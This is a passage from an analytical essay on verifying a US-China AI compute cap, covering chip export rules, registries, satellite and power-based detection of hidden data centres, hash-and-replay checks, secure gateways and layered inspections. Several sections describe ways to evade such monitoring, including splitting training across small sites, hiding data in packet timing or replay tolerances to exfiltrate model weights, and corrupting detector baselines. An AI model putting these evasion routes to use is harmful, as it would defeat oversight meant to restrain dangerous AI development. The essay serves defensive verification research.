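The United States restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing significant compute to firms that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for many American-owned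 buyers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that American export rules use. An H100 has 15,824 points, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which happens to be close to the size of the group in the example agreement. At the rate assumed there, 760 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks. The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a customer can't stay below the threshold by renting 500 in each of two connected buildings.

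The rule uses the customer's nationality because the chip's location was not enough, and location would not be enough for an agreement's registry either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A useful entry would therefore have to name the owner, the site operator and any customer renting a large group of chips. Negotiators would also have to decide which government should declare a Chinese company's training run on an American company's chips in Malaysia, because the run would go unreported if the US and China each left it to the other.

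American operators will now have to find out who controls their large customers. Some of that information could later go into a registry, but it will not always be right. For example, prosecutors say that Shao placed orders through his own companies to conceal that the servers were for Megaspeed.

The rule may also have made Beijing less willing to discuss registries. BIS, the export control office, said in its press release (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and BIS released the rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

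### Whose tracker?

Beijing has two good reasons to distrust an American-designed tracking system. The first is that the United States could use the same data to enforce its export controls. A Chinese company that declared smuggled Nvidia chips under an agreement would be giving American prosecutors evidence against itself, so it would probably leave them out. The two governments could solve this with an amnesty for chips already in China, but Congress would find that hard to accept while it is tightening the export rules.

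The second reason is that the tracker might serve as a backdoor. Whoever can sign a chip's firmware can change what the chip does. A hidden function could copy data, reveal the position of a military computer or switch off a data centre during a crisis.

China raised this fear publicly in 2025 over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April and allowed it again in July. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor" security risks in the H20 and to supply documents. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few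 days later its chief security officer wrote that they had no kill switches either and should never have them, since hackers could use them too.

China published no evidence of a backdoor. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, which also helped Huawei, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. But the concern was not absurd. Later that August, news reports based on unnamed sources said that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they suspected were bound for China (OODA Loop, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*). The trackers were not part of the chips' design, and the authorities used them only in certain investigations. Even so, a Chinese official who had read about them would want more than Nvidia's assurances.

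One answer is to publish the design of the chip's security components. Ansari names OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for the component that holds a chip's keys and checks its firmware. Chinese engineers could inspect the full design for hidden functions. They would still have to verify that the factory had built the chip to that design, and that the rest of the processor, whose design would remain secret, could not bypass it.

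Joint inspection of samples could help with that. Each side would pick chips at random from a delivery, take them apart and compare them with the published design. If the manufacturer had altered 5% of the chips, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, this would cost under $2 million. If the manufacturer had altered one chip in 1,000, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance of including one, costing $90 million. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a backdoor in a whole product line than one in a few chips meant for a particular customer. It also depends on inspectors recognising a small change among billions of transistors.

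The third option is for China and the United States each to build the tracking devices for the chips on its own territory. Neither government would need to fear a foreign device in its data centres, but each would have to trust reports from a device its rival had made. The other two methods could reduce that problem. For example, China could publish its design and let American inspectors choose some of the finished devices to take home and dismantle. The inspectors would also need seals between each device and its chip, because otherwise an owner could take the chip away and leave the device responding from the declared building.

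For the example agreement, the two governments might not need remote tracking. Inspectors at a declared site could run the random-number test on each chip over a local cable, check the answers against the registry, and leave without installing anything. Beijing could initially hand over only a cryptographic commitment to each site's registry entries and reveal the entries themselves when inspectors arrived. Between visits, Washington would not know whether the chips were still there. Because 1,000 chips would need a month to reach the cap, the inspectors would have to return every few weeks.

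## Finding data centres that were not declared

Inspectors with a registry can check every chip at a site they know about, but they don't know where undeclared sites are. If China left 1,000 H100s out of its declaration, the United States would first have to look for them from outside. Arms control experts use the term "national technical means" for a state's own methods of monitoring another state without its permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers among these methods. The paper adds that satellites would be more useful if the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's, as Washington and Moscow did in their nuclear treaties.

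### Five ways of looking

The sizes for satellite images and power supply in this table follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the rest are judgements.

| Method | Signs of a data centre | Size at which it works | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images** | Cooling equipment, rows of generators, a substation | About 10 megawatts (MW) and above | Warehouses and factories; for small sites, hospitals and hotels |
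| **Heat images** | A building that stays warm day and night | Not established | Factories that run around the clock |
| **Power supply** | A large load that hardly varies | About 10 MW, as a supporting clue | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| **Customs and purchase records** | Orders for chips and cooling equipment | Depends on the records more than on the site | Ordinary data centres |
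| **Intelligence and informants** | People or messages that mention the site | Any size, but small sites have fewer staff | Secret computing unrelated to AI |

Cooling equipment is the best visual clue, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together, since warehouses and factories rarely have all three. This approach can still miss sites such as Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

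Recognising a data centre is also much easier than finding one. Epoch AI found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, from a newspaper report, but a secret site would have no press coverage. In FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained image analyst concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. At a known site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, for example, the company building the data centre announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

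Heat images could help find data centres in buildings that look ordinary. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 metres across, but FAS leaves its use on data centres to future research. Small sites would be difficult to detect because a site that uses 1 MW gives off only about as much heat as strong midday sun delivers to 1,000 square metres of roof. The heat would stand out more at night, but so would the heat from factories that run night shifts.

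Data centres are also hard to tell apart from other sites in electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW, and many industrial plants also draw that much power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Lowering the threshold to 1 MW would add supermarkets and cold stores to the candidates. The United States would need spies or the cooperation of Chinese utilities to see the records, and a site with its own power plant might not appear in them. The records are most useful in combination with images, because a building that looks like an office but uses 10 MW warrants investigation.

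Customs data could reveal a country importing far more chips than its declared sites need, but it would miss Huawei chips that stay in China. Banks could report unusual payments, but 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each cost $30 million, which could easily go unnoticed in a national budget. Baker and colleagues would also ask the suppliers of other specialised data centre parts, but most of those parts go to sites that have nothing to do with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that non-AI work took more than 80% of data centres' power.

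Intelligence agencies could intercept messages about a secret site, but they would learn little from its network traffic because, during training, chips exchange most of their data over cables inside the site. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment can work even for underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching for unknown ones.

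### How reliable the 10 MW figure is

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents), as long as nobody is hiding them. They base this on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

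The drop occurs because smaller sites can use less conspicuous cooling. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s may have such towers on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. They would stand out there, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. Towers are not essential, however. Epoch AI identified air-cooled chillers at OpenAI's far larger site in Abilene, Texas. At 1 MW, the operator can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel. At 0.1 MW, the whole site fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

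Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure could also be too optimistic, because Clymer's result shows how many data centres the program recognised, but a search also depends on how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres. If it did so once in every 1,000 buildings, checking a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. FAS concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may not have clear visual features.

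The best evidence from an actual search is more encouraging. Epoch AI had traced 15% of the world's AI computing capacity to particular sites in November 2025, and by December 3, 2026, it put that share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. But its list is mostly American sites, where companies have to apply for public permits, and it warns that many sites below 100 MW may be missing. The search also did not test whether Epoch AI could find a site that a government was trying to keep secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide.

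### Why hidden chips are the weakest point

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors under an agreement that limits AI through chips must prevent violations at the sites they monitor, make sure that new chips go only to those sites, and find existing chips that a state has hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* examines how each task changes as the compute needed for a violation falls.

At a monitored site, inspectors can cut the power as a last resort, whether the site has 100 chips or 100,000. If tracking of new chips fails, governments can halt production. They have no similar last resort for a hidden site, because they don't know where it is. Smaller sites are also harder to tell apart from the growing number of similar buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to become intractable first.

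The analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. American inspectors could not cut the power to a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent, so the first two tasks may be harder in practice than this comparison suggests, though that does not make the third any easier.

### Where a cap could be set

A site with 1,000 H100s uses about 1 MW. A site with the same computing power but chips as inefficient as those at Horinger would use about 2 MW. Both are well below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The table extends the earlier calculation to sites of other sizes.

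| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | 1 month | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| **100,000** | 100 MW | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

Satellites can support a compute cap only if the sites they cannot detect are too small to exceed it. A site just below 10 MW could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the two governments expected to find any secret site within a year through other evidence, the lowest cap that satellites could support would be roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the example cap of 10²⁴. If sites with up to 100,000 H100s can be concealed, the lowest cap rises to 10²⁷ FLOP.

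The limits in published proposals fall both above and below this range. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a fixed limit on training. Two set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at 10²⁴.

A violator might get around even a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP by combining several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which together could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Each would use about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Even if splitting the work made it 30% more expensive, a state could afford it.

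A low cap must therefore depend mainly on controlling the chips. If every new chip went from the factory to a monitored site, governments would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. The hidden stock could not grow, and it would shrink as chips failed. The initial search would still be large. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips worldwide might remain unaccounted for.

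*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for data centres, partly for political reasons. A duty to declare every data centre above, say, 5 MW would cover classified government networks that may have no AI chips, and governments would be reluctant to let inspectors in.

### Smaller sites every year

Better algorithms and better chips both shrink the site needed to train a model of a given ability. Besides the threefold yearly saving from algorithms, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the work chips do per unit of electricity grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Together, these gains cut the power needed by a factor of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 a year. A model that needs a 10 MW site today would need only 1 MW after about 18 months.

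Tracking new chips would slow this down, because a hidden project would have to keep using its old ones. Only better algorithms would then shrink the site, and the same reduction would take about 25 months, seven months longer than without tracking. The extra time would help with planning inspections but would not make a low cap safe for long.

These dates are very uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the top of that range, the site would shrink from 10 MW to 1 MW in about six months, even if chips improved no faster than usual.

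Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. A limit on training works only if training dangerous models requires large, monitored sites and models below the limit are safe. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Spreading training over many small sites and selling chips to owners nobody tracks also undermine the first. Governments might make the problem worse by stockpiling chips if they expect a ban.

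Detection becomes much harder once someone has trained a dangerous model. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights (the numbers that make up a model) take up only about a terabyte for the largest open models, and no one can reliably prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor inference on groups of chips far too small for satellites to find.

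Barnett examines 15 ways in which governments could lose control and considers five almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model, but a refusal to accept international inspections is reversible. *The Closing Window* recommends early action because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Governments should find out where existing chips are, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. The United States and China could also exchange the locations of their major AI data centres.

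The argument about irreversibility is convincing, since nobody can recall a published model or make researchers forget a method. How soon governments must act is less clear. *The Closing Window* counts a model as too dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, give substantial help in developing one that could, or be modified to do either. But it acknowledges that nobody can yet measure reliably whether a model has reached that point, or know a model's abilities before training it. Nobody can therefore calculate when a small site could train a dangerous one. This uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions that have few drawbacks. Exchanging locations would have few, at least for commercial sites, but limits on chip sales would cost manufacturers money and leave other countries dependent on foreign data centres.

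### Will the most capable systems need large sites?

Falling compute needs might matter less if the best models keep growing. Better algorithms help everyone who has access to them, so a developer with more chips should remain ahead. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If a hidden project had the same algorithms but could not add chips, its rivals' compute advantage would grow at that rate.

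Frontier data centres are also easy to detect. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, more than a hundred times the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. On current trends, the largest training run could soon use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

Plan A, a proposal for a verified US-China deal, relies partly on this reasoning. Its case, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, is that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But if the world has around 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1% is 200,000, enough for 200 violations the size of the example. *Additional research for Plan A* reports differing intuitions within the team about covert projects and "substantial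 uncertainty" about its modelling.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the two governments fear. If Washington fears that Beijing will secretly build the world's most powerful AI and gain a military advantage, a small hidden site is a limited threat as long as American developers keep advancing. If the danger is a model that can help terrorists make a biological weapon, a better American model does not remove it, and a small site would eventually be able to build such a model as compute needs fall.

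The reply is also weaker under a strict agreement, because large developers stay ahead only if the rules let them use their larger sites. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, declared training runs would stop at that level, while a secret site with 10,000 H100s could complete one 130 times larger in a year. The violator could then have the most capable model in the world with a site far smaller than Colossus 2.

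## Checking what declared chips are doing

American inspectors could visit a declared Chinese data centre, count 10,000 H100s and find every one in the registry, yet those chips could still pass the example cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Washington would want to know what the chips are computing, while the operator would want to keep its models, training data and customers' questions secret. Neither government would trust a computer supplied by the other to check the computation and protect those secrets.

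Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could work despite this. It monitors the data centre's cables instead of relying on the chips, so engineers could add it to existing sites. In the description below, China operates the data centre and the United States checks it, but under an agreement each country would check the other in the same way.

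### From a cable to a verdict

Data leaves the site as light in optical fibres. A network tap can start with a splitter, which is two glass fibres fused so that some of the light passes from the first into the second. It has no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. Inside the building, the second fibre leads to an American device that calculates a hash of each batch of traffic.

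A hash is a short string like those used in the cryptographic commitments described earlier. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces a hash of 256 bits, or 64 characters, whether the input is one word or an entire model. Changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash or to recover a long, unknown input from its hash.

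The American device sends only the hashes out of the building. Another splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that no secrets left with them. The operator keeps the traffic itself but cannot alter it undetected once Washington has the hashes, because altered traffic would no longer match them.

Days or months later, Washington picks some of the hashes at random and asks to check the traffic behind them. The operator takes that traffic into a sealed facility on the site, along with the model and settings used. Computers there check that the traffic matches the recorded hash and then repeat the calculation. If the record is a chatbot's answer, they put the same question to the same model and compare the two answers.

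Cankaya's draft recommends using at least three groups of computers for this, one trusted by each government and one by a third party. They connect to outside networks only through a few controlled links. Every group receives the same data, and a result, which can be as simple as "matches" or "does not match", leaves the facility only if all the groups agree on it. Nobody has to trust the AI chips that do the heavy calculation, because a much simpler device controls them and withholds the recorded answer, so a rigged chip cannot pass the test by repeating it.

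This duplication is necessary because the two governments probably could not build one computer that both trusted. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic equipment that rivals can share, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

An operator that cannot produce the traffic, or produces traffic with the wrong hash, has clearly failed the check. A replay that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the record may be false, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the operator may have logged a setting incorrectly.

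### Why an honest replay can differ

AI chips round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, the sum, 1.004, rounds to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Chips split long sums among many small processors. The order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software version, how the operator divides the work between chips and how many requests the chips process together. A different order can change the result slightly. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences those that follow, so a tiny difference can change the rest of an answer and its hash.

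One solution is to log these conditions and reproduce them exactly. According to Cankaya's draft, the only condition that keeps changing during inference is the number of requests in a batch, which can be logged as a single whole number. Cankaya also points out that DeepSeek's inference code for its V4 model gives identical results however it groups the requests.

The alternative is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines two tests. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the data, and a numerical match within a set tolerance shows that the calculation was correct. *OVIG* (2026) uses a tolerance for training, which is hard to replay exactly on systems built for speed. It compares gradients, the corrections that training calculates for a model at each step, and allows for the differences that honest replays on other hardware produce.

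Training is also harder to check because each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the operator has to save the model regularly to let anyone replay a piece from the middle. A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that exact replay would also force operators to control every piece of software in a training system and recheck it after each update, and expected this to drive serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that most inference software already gives repeatable results, but elsewhere in the discussion called training a "different beast". Cankaya suggested starting with inference and examining finished models until training can be verified.

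### How many replays are enough

Suppose a share *f* of the records is false. A randomly chosen record is accurate with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them are all accurate with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance that *n* replays reveal at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, replaying 300 chosen at random gives a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 replays. The number needed for 95% is roughly 3/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of records that are false, however many records there are. Deterrence may require far fewer replays. In the payoff example from the first section, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection passed one third, which takes 41 replays when 1% of the records are false.

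The size of a site still matters, because the same violation is a smaller share of a larger site's work. The table assumes that an operator uses 10²⁴ FLOP for secret training in one month and fills the gap with invented records, each covering the same amount of computing.

| Site | False share of the month's records | Replays for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000 H100s** | 10% | 29 |
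| **Horinger** (81,000 H100-equivalents) | 1.2% | about 240 |
| **Colossus 2** (about 1.2 million) | 0.09% | about 3,500 |

This arithmetic works only if the records are complete, because replays cannot find traffic that bypasses the tap. Washington must also choose the records at random, and only after receiving the hashes, so that the operator cannot prepare. Beijing may worry that Washington will pick records for their commercial value. To prevent this, each side could choose a secret number and send the other a hash of it. They would then reveal the numbers and combine them to select the records. Neither could steer the result, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's.

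The formula also assumes that a replay always exposes a false record. If a replay does so only half the time, Washington needs about twice as many replays.

More replays also mean more false alarms. If one honest replay in 1,000 fails because of a fault, a batch of 300 has a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. Repeating the failed replay would clear up most false alarms caused by random faults, but a replay with a wrongly logged setting would fail every time. Cankaya warns in the draft that frequent faults would weaken deterrence, because a violator could pass off cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya calls for tests of how often the system fails and why, and for an agreed investigation procedure.

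Replaying parts of a training run can take a lot of computing. If a month-long run on 1,000 chips is divided into 10,000 segments of about four minutes, replaying 300 of them uses 3% of the computing in the original run, enough to keep 100 chips busy for about nine days. With 100,000 shorter segments, the share falls to 0.3%, but the operator has to save the model ten times as often.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed facility unnecessary. They let an operator prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Cankaya's draft cites a system that takes about 13 minutes on one older Nvidia chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, they would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of requests at a site with 200,000 chips broke the rules.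 Larger models would need more chips, and reproducing AI chips' exact rounding inside such a proof is still unsolved.

### A gateway for all traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a "secure gateway device" that would handle all traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

The gateway hashes the contents of the traffic and sends the hashes to the checking side. Even if the traffic is copied, an operator could hide messages in the timing of the data packets or in technical fields that the hashes do not cover. The gateway therefore releases the packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides generate together. Splitters let each side watch the components that the other relies on.

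Storing the traffic would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site where 100,000 chips generate 200 million tokens per second, each wrapped in 200 bytes of formatting. A year's output would fill about 1.26 million terabytes. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site, and compression could reduce the storage cost considerably. Cankaya and colleagues also recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, because the checking side could identify a shorter message by hashing every likely one and comparing the results.

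The largest remaining leak comes from replays that tolerate small differences in a model's answers, because an operator can hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 chips running at full speed, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would stop most of this leak, so rounding differences matter for security as well as for false alarms.

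Even a perfect gateway would not stop chips inside the site from training a secret model. It would make the model hard to get out, provided guards also stopped anyone from carrying it out on a drive. That would make a secret run less useful, but the operator would still have broken the cap.

Taps between servers could reveal more about training. Baker and colleagues calculate that a connection carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps could store only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that the chips ran only the declared code. Connections between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

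### Measuring electricity

Sensors on the power supply could show how long each chip was working. Inspectors could compare this time with the declared work. If replayed inference accounted for nearly all of the working time, little would be left for secret training.

But nobody can say exactly how long a job should take. Baker and colleagues report that a chip can reach anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Suppose an operator declares that an inference job will keep 5,000 H100s busy for a month, but can finish it in 80% of that time. The remaining time is equivalent to 1,000 chips for a month, enough to reach the example cap. At Horinger, hiding only 1.2% of the chip time would be enough. This bookkeeping is therefore much too imprecise to enforce such a low cap at large sites.

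Inspectors could learn more from how power use changes over time, because training and inference have different patterns. Ansari cites programs that used power use, network traffic and chip activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The programs ran in cooperative cloud environments, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such programs against deliberate deception.

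Two studies from 2026 have since reported such tests, both summarised in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training from a chip's electric current with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with data from the chips' own sensors. Both studies also disguised some of the training. Detection stayed high against most disguises but fell against some that the detection programs had not seen before, to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other, where an additional test brought it back to at least 98%.

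Kimpson's own study, published in November 2026, trained a program to recognise permitted work and flag everything else, rather than to recognise forbidden work. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, doing inference or training a small model. The program learned only from the idle and inference recordings, then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

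In a test of continuous monitoring, the program detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference, typically three seconds after training began. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm is a good result for a single chip, but the same rate would be a problem at a large site. If each of 1,000 chips had its own probe, inspectors would receive more than 2,700 false alarms a day. They could ignore most of them by responding only when many chips raise alarms together, which a large training run would cause but independent faults rarely would. Kimpson did not test groups of chips, or an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. The model in the experiment had 168 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

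The operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work by secretly training a model while inspectors make them. The program would then treat training as normal and miss later training, with no alarm to reveal the mistake. If inspectors accidentally left out a permitted activity, they would usually notice, because the program would keep raising alarms about it. An agreement would therefore have to give inspectors close control of the chips during the first recordings, and probably again after major software changes.

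### Six layers

None of these methods is reliable enough alone. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself. They considered rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They drew on existing research and interviews with 18 experts.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Signed records that chips make of their own work | The other side's suppliers may have built in a flaw |
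| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Sensors and replay** | Power use, and repeated samples of the work | Large margins of error |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Employees who report violations | Violators can use a small, loyal team |
| **Interviews** | Contradictions in employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

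Several weak layers of monitoring are strong together when their failures are independent. Suppose three layers each detect half of all violations. If their failures are unrelated, a violation escapes all three one time in eight, so together they detect 87.5%. If all three fail for the same reason, they miss the same violations, and detection stays at 50%.

It makes sense to combine monitoring equipment with human sources, because a flaw in the design of a network tap does not make an engineer less likely to report a secret project. The two can also support each other, because an operator who wants to tamper with the equipment usually needs help from staff who might report it.

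Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely independent", and the three technical ones share weak points. Taps and power sensors both send their data to secure computers for analysis, so someone who broke into those computers could defeat both layers. They also depend on the same guards and cameras. The 87.5% in the example is therefore an upper limit for three layers of that quality.

Each layer also has to cover both declared and undeclared work, and a violator will choose whichever the inspectors check worst.

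### What works today and what is missing

Much of the equipment already exists in some form, but nobody has shown that it works against a hostile state. The table draws on the sources above.

| Part | Current state | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Billing records and electricity meters** | In daily use | Independent checks, and records from companies that own their chips |
| **Network taps** | Sold commercially and used by stock exchanges | Versions that both governments accept |
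| **Gateway** | Design and a slow software simulation | A working device |
| **Exact replay of inference** | Demonstrated on a model with 4 billion parameters | Faster software, and tests on large sites |
| **Replay of training** | Experiments | Repeatable results at scale, and reliable ways to expose forged records |
| **Recognising work from electricity use** | Tests on individual chips | Tests on large groups of chips and against opponents who adapt |
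| **Sealed facility** | Concept | Agreed security rules, a building and tests |

Cankaya and colleagues expect a trial version of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a little for parts. The trial would need only one server, one gateway and one checking computer. At a real site, the main difficulties would be physical security and defence against skilled hackers. Cankaya and colleagues do not estimate the cost of either.

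Full deployment is a much larger project. The goals in Cankaya's draft are for monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and for engineers to be able to install it within weeks or months. At $30,000 per H100, 1% would be $30 million for 100,000 chips and about $6 billion for the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world. These goals are for a future design, and there is no evidence yet that anyone can meet them.

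Research funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues found that little or no work was being done in early 2025 on most of the problems they list. They mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices that would monitor chips, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware.

More money would not remove every delay. Baker and colleagues propose developing and piloting the equipment first, then having the best available hackers attack it, and only then producing it in large numbers. New security features inside the chips would take longest.

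### Building equipment that both sides trust

The two sides could design the equipment together, publish the designs, and inspect samples, as already described for chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping the designs as simple as possible and letting each side watch the other's production. This is easier for a network tap than for an AI chip. A tap can use a type of chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, which makes it harder for a factory to plan a hidden function in advance.

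In Cankaya's draft, each government instead supplies its own computers, and the two need to jointly inspect only simple parts such as glass splitters. This avoids most arguments about whose electronics to trust, but it means an American-controlled computer would process Chinese models inside the sealed facility. The draft acknowledges that even a few bits leaked from that room could matter, so it proposes keeping the facility small, perhaps three server racks, and guarding it much more closely than the rest of the site.

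Some tests have begun. Amodo is building a pilot replay system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. These tests are useful, but they cannot convince Beijing by themselves, because it would want its own engineers to attack the equipment.

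Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Their governments had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but had never ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. After the experiment they agreed on the methods, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

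A version for AI could start with one monitored rack in each country. Each country's engineers would try to hide training on their own rack while the other country's engineers looked for it. The racks could hold older chips that both countries already have, which would avoid a dispute over exports. Counting the missed violations and false alarms would give both governments measured values for calculations like those in the payoff example.

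Such a contest would probably make the equipment look safer than it is, because each side's intelligence agencies would have a reason to save their best methods for later and could practise on copies of the equipment in secret. The contest would still expose ordinary design mistakes and give the engineers who would run the system some experience of working together.

### Switching chips off

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off any chips whose work inspectors cannot identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect shutdown to remain reliable even when every other method leaves doubts.

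Checking that declared chips are disconnected needs no new technology. An H100 uses up to 700 watts when working and none when disconnected, so an ordinary power meter can detect the difference. Cameras and seals would show whether anyone had reconnected the chips or taken them away. Inspectors would learn nothing about the owner's models or data.

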